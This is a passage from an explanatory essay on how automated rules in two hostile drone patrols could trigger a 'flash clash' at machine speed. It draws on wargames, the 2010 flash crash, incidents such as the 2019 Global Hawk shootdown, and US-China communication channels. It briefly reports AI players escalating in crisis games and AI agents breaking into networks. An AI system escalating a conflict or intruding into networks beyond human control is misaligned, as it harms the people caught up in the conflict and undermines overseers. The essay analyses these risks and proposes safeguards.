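| 56 s | 12 km | Missiles averaging 1,000 metres per second hit |
| 80 s | 0 km | The patrols would have met |

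A pilot who needs 30 seconds to read a warning and send an order is four seconds too late. At 40 seconds, both patrols meet the firing condition and fire. Each side will then record an incoming missile within about a second of its own launch, and each government may sincerely believe the other started the fight.

Rules can also combine badly within one team, but an air force can look for that by testing the team. Blue might even find this loop by running its software against a copy of itself in a simulator, but it couldn't find a loop that depends on a Red rule it doesn't know about.

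The loop is also easy to break. If either side's drones turn away when tracked, the patrols don't fly at each other. If both sides require a person's approval to fire, the drones may still pass dangerously close, but neither side shoots automatically. Similar encounters between human crews have sometimes ended badly. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. Nobody fired, but the Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. Military pilots usually know that the other side doesn't want a war that day, but software takes this into account only if somebody has designed it to.

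### From a flash crash to a flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that runs out of control at machine speed. He takes the name from the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

According to the regulators' report, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law estimates the market losses at roughly $1 trillion, though prices recovered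 most of the fall that afternoon.

Much like the two patrols, each program followed a simple rule and reacted to what the others did. But Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators use circuit breakers to stop trading in a stock whose price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have nothing similar.

In 2010 the market-wide circuit breakers didn't trip because prices hadn't fallen far enough. But an automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange gave buyers time to return, and futures prices began to recover. The exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators later added circuit breakers for individual stocks. Two hostile air forces have no common rules like those of an exchange, so nobody has the authority to pause both sides' aircraft. A missile hit also can't be cancelled. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes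 the broader case for judging military automation in its institutional context.

In other ways, though, a war is harder to start by accident than a market crash, because weapons and aircraft have to travel, while trades take a tiny fraction of a second. Four drones with two missiles each can fire all eight within seconds, but then they have none left. If the nearest reinforcements are 400 kilometres away and fly at 250 metres per second, they need about 27 minutes to arrive, which gives leaders some time to decide whether to send them.

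Leaders sometimes overrule their own plans when they have time to reconsider. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a missile in Cuba shot down an American U-2, they would attack the site responsible. Four days later, on 27 October 1962, a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson, but Kennedy did not order the attack. An automatic rule based on the earlier agreement would have triggered it.

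A "flash clash" between patrols therefore seems much more likely than a flash war. For a clash to become a war without a political decision, governments would have to automate several further steps. For example, a clash might automatically loosen the firing rules for every patrol along the border, and missile batteries on the ground might automatically fire at the base that the opposing drones came from. Air forces can choose not to automate those steps and still let the drones in each patrol coordinate. Cyberattacks are more worrying in this respect, because they need no aircraft and can spread almost immediately.

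### What happened in the wargames

RAND, an American research organisation, explored these questions in a wargame set in a future East Asian crisis. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, report that the speed of autonomous systems led to *inadvertent escalation*, meaning that actions escalated the conflict without anyone intending them to. They also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down.

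In the game, players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This could be dangerous, because if switching drones to automatic fire is a way to look determined, leaders will be most tempted to do it in a crisis, when an accident would matter most.

RAND also found that crewed systems might be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. Shooting down a crewed aircraft could kill people, so an attacker has to consider how the other side would react. A drone patrol may be a less convincing sign that a country will defend an ally, even if it can fight just as well.

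The game is good evidence that experienced players can run into this problem unintentionally, but a single exploratory scenario can't establish how often machines would cause escalation. The result also depends partly on the organisers' decisions about how fast the imaginary systems reacted and what they did. Wong and colleagues recommended running more games and checking each new weapon and operating concept for its potential to cause escalation.

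League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a military crisis game in which AI players made the decisions for two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. An AI player might escalate because of its training, its instructions or the way the organisers built the scenario. Until researchers can separate these causes, such games can't predict what another system would do. Such games are also a poor guide to machine teams in the air, because their players act as governments, while a patrol drone chooses headings, radar modes and targets.

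CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews fears in this literature that go beyond the speed of autonomous weapons. For example, planners might rely on faulty recommendations from software they can't inspect, and governments might misjudge how AI has changed the balance of power. Both could happen even if humans piloted every drone.

### What happens when the lost aircraft has no pilot

UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky to leaders. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg partly agrees. Summarizing his theory in *Game of Drones*, he argues that replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes clashes more frequent, but also less intense because losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate.

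Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the second half of that claim in *Wargame of Drones*, using what he calls comparative wargames. He gave national security professionals crisis scenarios in which an opponent shot down an American military aircraft, and randomly assigned groups to lose either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the difference in the groups' responses could reasonably be attributed to whether the aircraft had a pilot aboard. Players who had lost a drone showed more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the finding.

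These wargames are the best-designed evidence on any of the three routes because they had a comparison group, which most wargames lack. But the players didn't face voters, grieving families or a real enemy, and people who do may respond differently. Each scenario also began with the shoot-down, so the games couldn't measure whether drones make shoot-downs more common.

Both halves matter to the total risk. Suppose that crewed flights near a hostile coast lead to one shoot-down per decade, with a 20% chance that it escalates. That is an average of 0.2 escalations per decade. If leaders send drones instead and lose five per decade, with a 2% chance of escalation each time, the average falls to 0.1. But if the chance is 5%, the average rises to 0.25, and the drones have made escalation more likely although each incident is only a quarter as dangerous. (These numbers are invented, and nobody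 has good estimates of the real ones.)

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) argues that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries but then called them off. He said that killing an estimated 150 people wouldn't have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Iran said it had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft flying nearby.

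The events of the following winter seem to support the same conclusion. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia, and a week after the rocket attack it killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. But by then a crowd had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and tension had been building for months. The drone case is also less reassuring than it looks, since Trump said he stopped the strikes ten minutes before they were due.

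A drone incident can also grow by drawing in crewed aircraft. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had flown into Israel from Syria. Israeli jets then attacked the drone's control site in Syria, and Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets, whose crew ejected. Israel responded by attacking about a dozen more targets, including Syrian air defences, within hours of the drone's loss. The exchange ended within a day.

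Space Daily reports that Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book that drone incidents create "new rungs on the escalation ladder". He thinks states can use and lose drones in a dispute without moving to wider military action. That may be true of a surveillance drone flying alone, as in 2019. But a machine team can lose four or eight aircraft in a minute, and an opponent who destroys a whole patrol may seem to be starting a campaign.

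In these experiments, the side that showed restraint had lost only a drone. If Blue's drones mistakenly kill the pilot of a Red fighter, Red has lost a person. Blue may explain that the software made an error, but Red has no way to check this and some reason to suspect a convenient excuse. A machine team that can fire may kill people by mistake as well as lose drones, and the experiments cover only the loss of drones, which is the less dangerous case.

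### When waiting looks dangerous

Pressure to strike first can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Blue and Red each have ten drones, and a surprise attack by all ten would destroy six of the other side's. If Blue fires first, Red's four survivors reply and destroy 2.4 drones on average, so Blue keeps 7.6. If Blue waits, it keeps four drones if Red attacks and all ten if Red doesn't.

A Blue commander who cared only about the number of surviving drones would therefore wait as long as the chance of a Red attack seemed to be below 40%. More generally, if a first strike destroys a share *f* of the other side, the commander would wait while the chance of an attack is less than

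**1 − f**

The limit is 70% if a first strike destroys 30%, but only 10% if it destroys 90%. Red can make the same calculation, and if it suspects that Blue is close to its limit, it has more reason to fire. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Real commanders also consider the consequences of starting a war, which should make them wait much longer.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that autonomous weapons increase the risk of starting or widening a war. Swarms could attack from many directions at short notice, and each side would know that it might lose its own swarm if it hesitated. If two swarms operate close together in a crisis, neither side will have been able to test how its software interacts with the other's. A reflection of the sun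 that looks like a rocket flame, or an unexpected turn, might then set off an exchange of fire that nobody can stop. Altmann and Sauer also expect the technology to spread easily, because much of it comes from civilian software and hardware, and they recommend international limits.

Their argument is strongest for large numbers of armed drones that operate close to an opponent with permission to fire, and weaker for cheap drones spread over many bases or kept in the air. Coordination could raise *f* by stopping several attackers from choosing the same target, but dispersal could lower it by making the targets hard to find. A government that can tolerate losing a drone patrol also has less reason to panic about losing one than about losing a squadron of pilots.

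The political scientist Michael Horowitz takes a more conditional view in *When Speed Kills* (2019), published before he joined the Pentagon. The greater speed of autonomous weapons might push leaders to strike first or to hand over more decisions if they fear losing to faster opponents, and humans might lose control of the weapons. But armed forces also want weapons that do what commanders intend, which is a reason not to field unpredictable ones. Much therefore depends on how reliable the weapons become and how states use them.

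Horowitz also emphasises uncertainty. Satellite images can show how many aircraft are on a runway, but not whether those aircraft need a person's approval to fire. An opponent might therefore assume the worst even about an air force with very cautious software. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre says that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but each may do so because it expects its rivals to.

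Altmann and Sauer identify real ways for a crisis to go wrong, but Horowitz is more persuasive about how likely they are. Altmann and Sauer's scenario depends entirely on choices about distance, numbers and permission to fire, which governments can still make differently.

### Testing the safeguards on the two patrols

The simplest safeguard is a more cautious default, in which Blue's drones turn away from anything that tracks them. This ends the loop after the first round. But Red may learn that it can push Blue's patrol out of its own sector just by switching on its radars. A compromise would let the drones keep their course and report the tracking, while another drone watches from further back.

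A rule against firing first is more promising, and machine speed makes it easier to follow. If Red fires at 20 kilometres, its missiles take 16 seconds to arrive. Blue's drones can detect the launch and fire back within a second or two, but a person who needs 20 seconds would be too late. In the example with ten drones on each side, all ten Blue drones could now fire before Red's missiles hit them, so Red would gain nothing by firing first.

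This works only if the drones reliably detect a launch. After a false alarm, such as the sun's reflection in Altmann and Sauer's example, Blue would fire first, but its software would record the shot as a reply. Blue might also get no warning of a missile fired by a silent drone from an unexpected direction. Designers could require two different kinds of sensor to confirm a launch, but that would take a few of those 16 seconds. Blue must also accept that it may lose some drones before any of its missiles arrive, which is easier when nobody is on board.

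Buffer zones give people more time to decide, but they are hardest to agree on where they are most needed. At a closing speed of 500 metres per second, each extra 10 kilometres adds 20 seconds. The two patrols would need to start 87 kilometres apart for people to have two minutes to decide before the last safe moment to turn back. That gap is reasonable over open ocean, but it would take up two thirds of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point, where the strait is about 130 kilometres wide. Chinese aircraft have also regularly crossed the line down the middle of the strait since 2022.

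Requiring a person to approve the first shot prevents the automatic exchange at 40 seconds. The rule doesn't require approval for every later shot, so it slows the drones little once a fight has begun. If the person is too slow or out of contact, the drones hold their fire. Blue can adopt this rule alone and be sure it won't start the fight by accident, though Red might still start it. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require such approval, so an American commander or the Air Force would have to add it.

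A pilot who must approve a shot should also get an earlier warning of the encounter. A pilot who first learns of it at 20 kilometres sees four hostile aircraft tracking the patrol and closing fast, and may well approve a shot that better-informed people would have avoided. A warning at 40 kilometres leaves more choices, including turning back.

Incident agreements can prevent some of the behaviour that starts the loop. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks against each other's ships and aircraft. But the agreement defined "aircraft" as *manned* military aircraft, so its rules for aircraft wouldn't apply to either patrol. A 2014 multinational code for encounters at sea advises commanders to avoid pointing fire-control radars at other vessels and aircraft. A similar rule for drones that specified an exact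 distance would be easy to program.

Rules about outward behaviour are also easier to verify than promises about software. If Blue's drones break an agreement by pointing a fire-control radar at Red's drones, Red's warning receivers detect it, but Red can't observe whether a person in a distant cockpit approved the action.

A hotline is no use during the 80 seconds, but it could be valuable in the half hour afterwards, when two governments with conflicting records have to decide what happened and whether to send more aircraft. It only works if the other side answers. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have used it little. In February 2023, after an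 American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. The balloon had no crew and its loss led to no military retaliation, but the refused call is a bad sign for a clash with casualties.

### Does the new US-China channel cover military aircraft?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up what the American statement called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The Chinese statement said that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan classes the arrangement as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and reduces the risk of accidental escalation. It isn't arms control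 because it has no enforcement or verification.

The published terms neither include nor exclude military aircraft. An earlier, broader proposal might have obliged each side to tell the other when an autonomous system did something that could look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters. A drone patrol that fired by mistake would fit that description.

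Since the summit, officials and experts have mostly discussed other dangers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts expect the channel to handle AI agents that break into computer networks, accidental cyberattacks on places such as hospitals, and threats to nuclear command systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the preparatory talks, spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel led by finance officials and AI specialists might also be the wrong place to report a drone that strayed over a boundary.

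China and the US handle military encounters separately from the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) lists the AI channel and faster work on military crisis communications as separate results of the September talks. Officials from both defence departments met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and agreed that practical ways to communicate are important, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two governments are also preparing a memorandum on crisis communication, but haven't published its terms.

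Later that month, the two militaries met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for air and maritime encounters. These rules are the closest thing the two countries have to an agreement on how the patrols should behave. The report doesn't mention uncrewed aircraft.

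Trump and Xi made a more striking promise when they met in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Nobody has defined a major operation or said how either country would monitor the other. Two drones exchanging missiles over the sea probably wouldn't count as a major operation, but the exchange could lead to one.

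In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published before the September summit, an American and a Chinese expert each proposed safeguards to close these gaps. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the same words for very different levels of autonomy. His co-author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, warned that a country under attack might be unable to tell whether a rival's system had malfunctioned or followed orders. She was writing about cyberattacks, but Blue and Red could face the same problem.

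Neither government has endorsed these proposals. The two sides could explicitly extend the existing encounter rules to uncrewed aircraft, with a minimum distance and a ban on pointing fire-control radars at each other. This change is less ambitious but might help more when two drone patrols meet. The two militaries already meet every year to review those rules.
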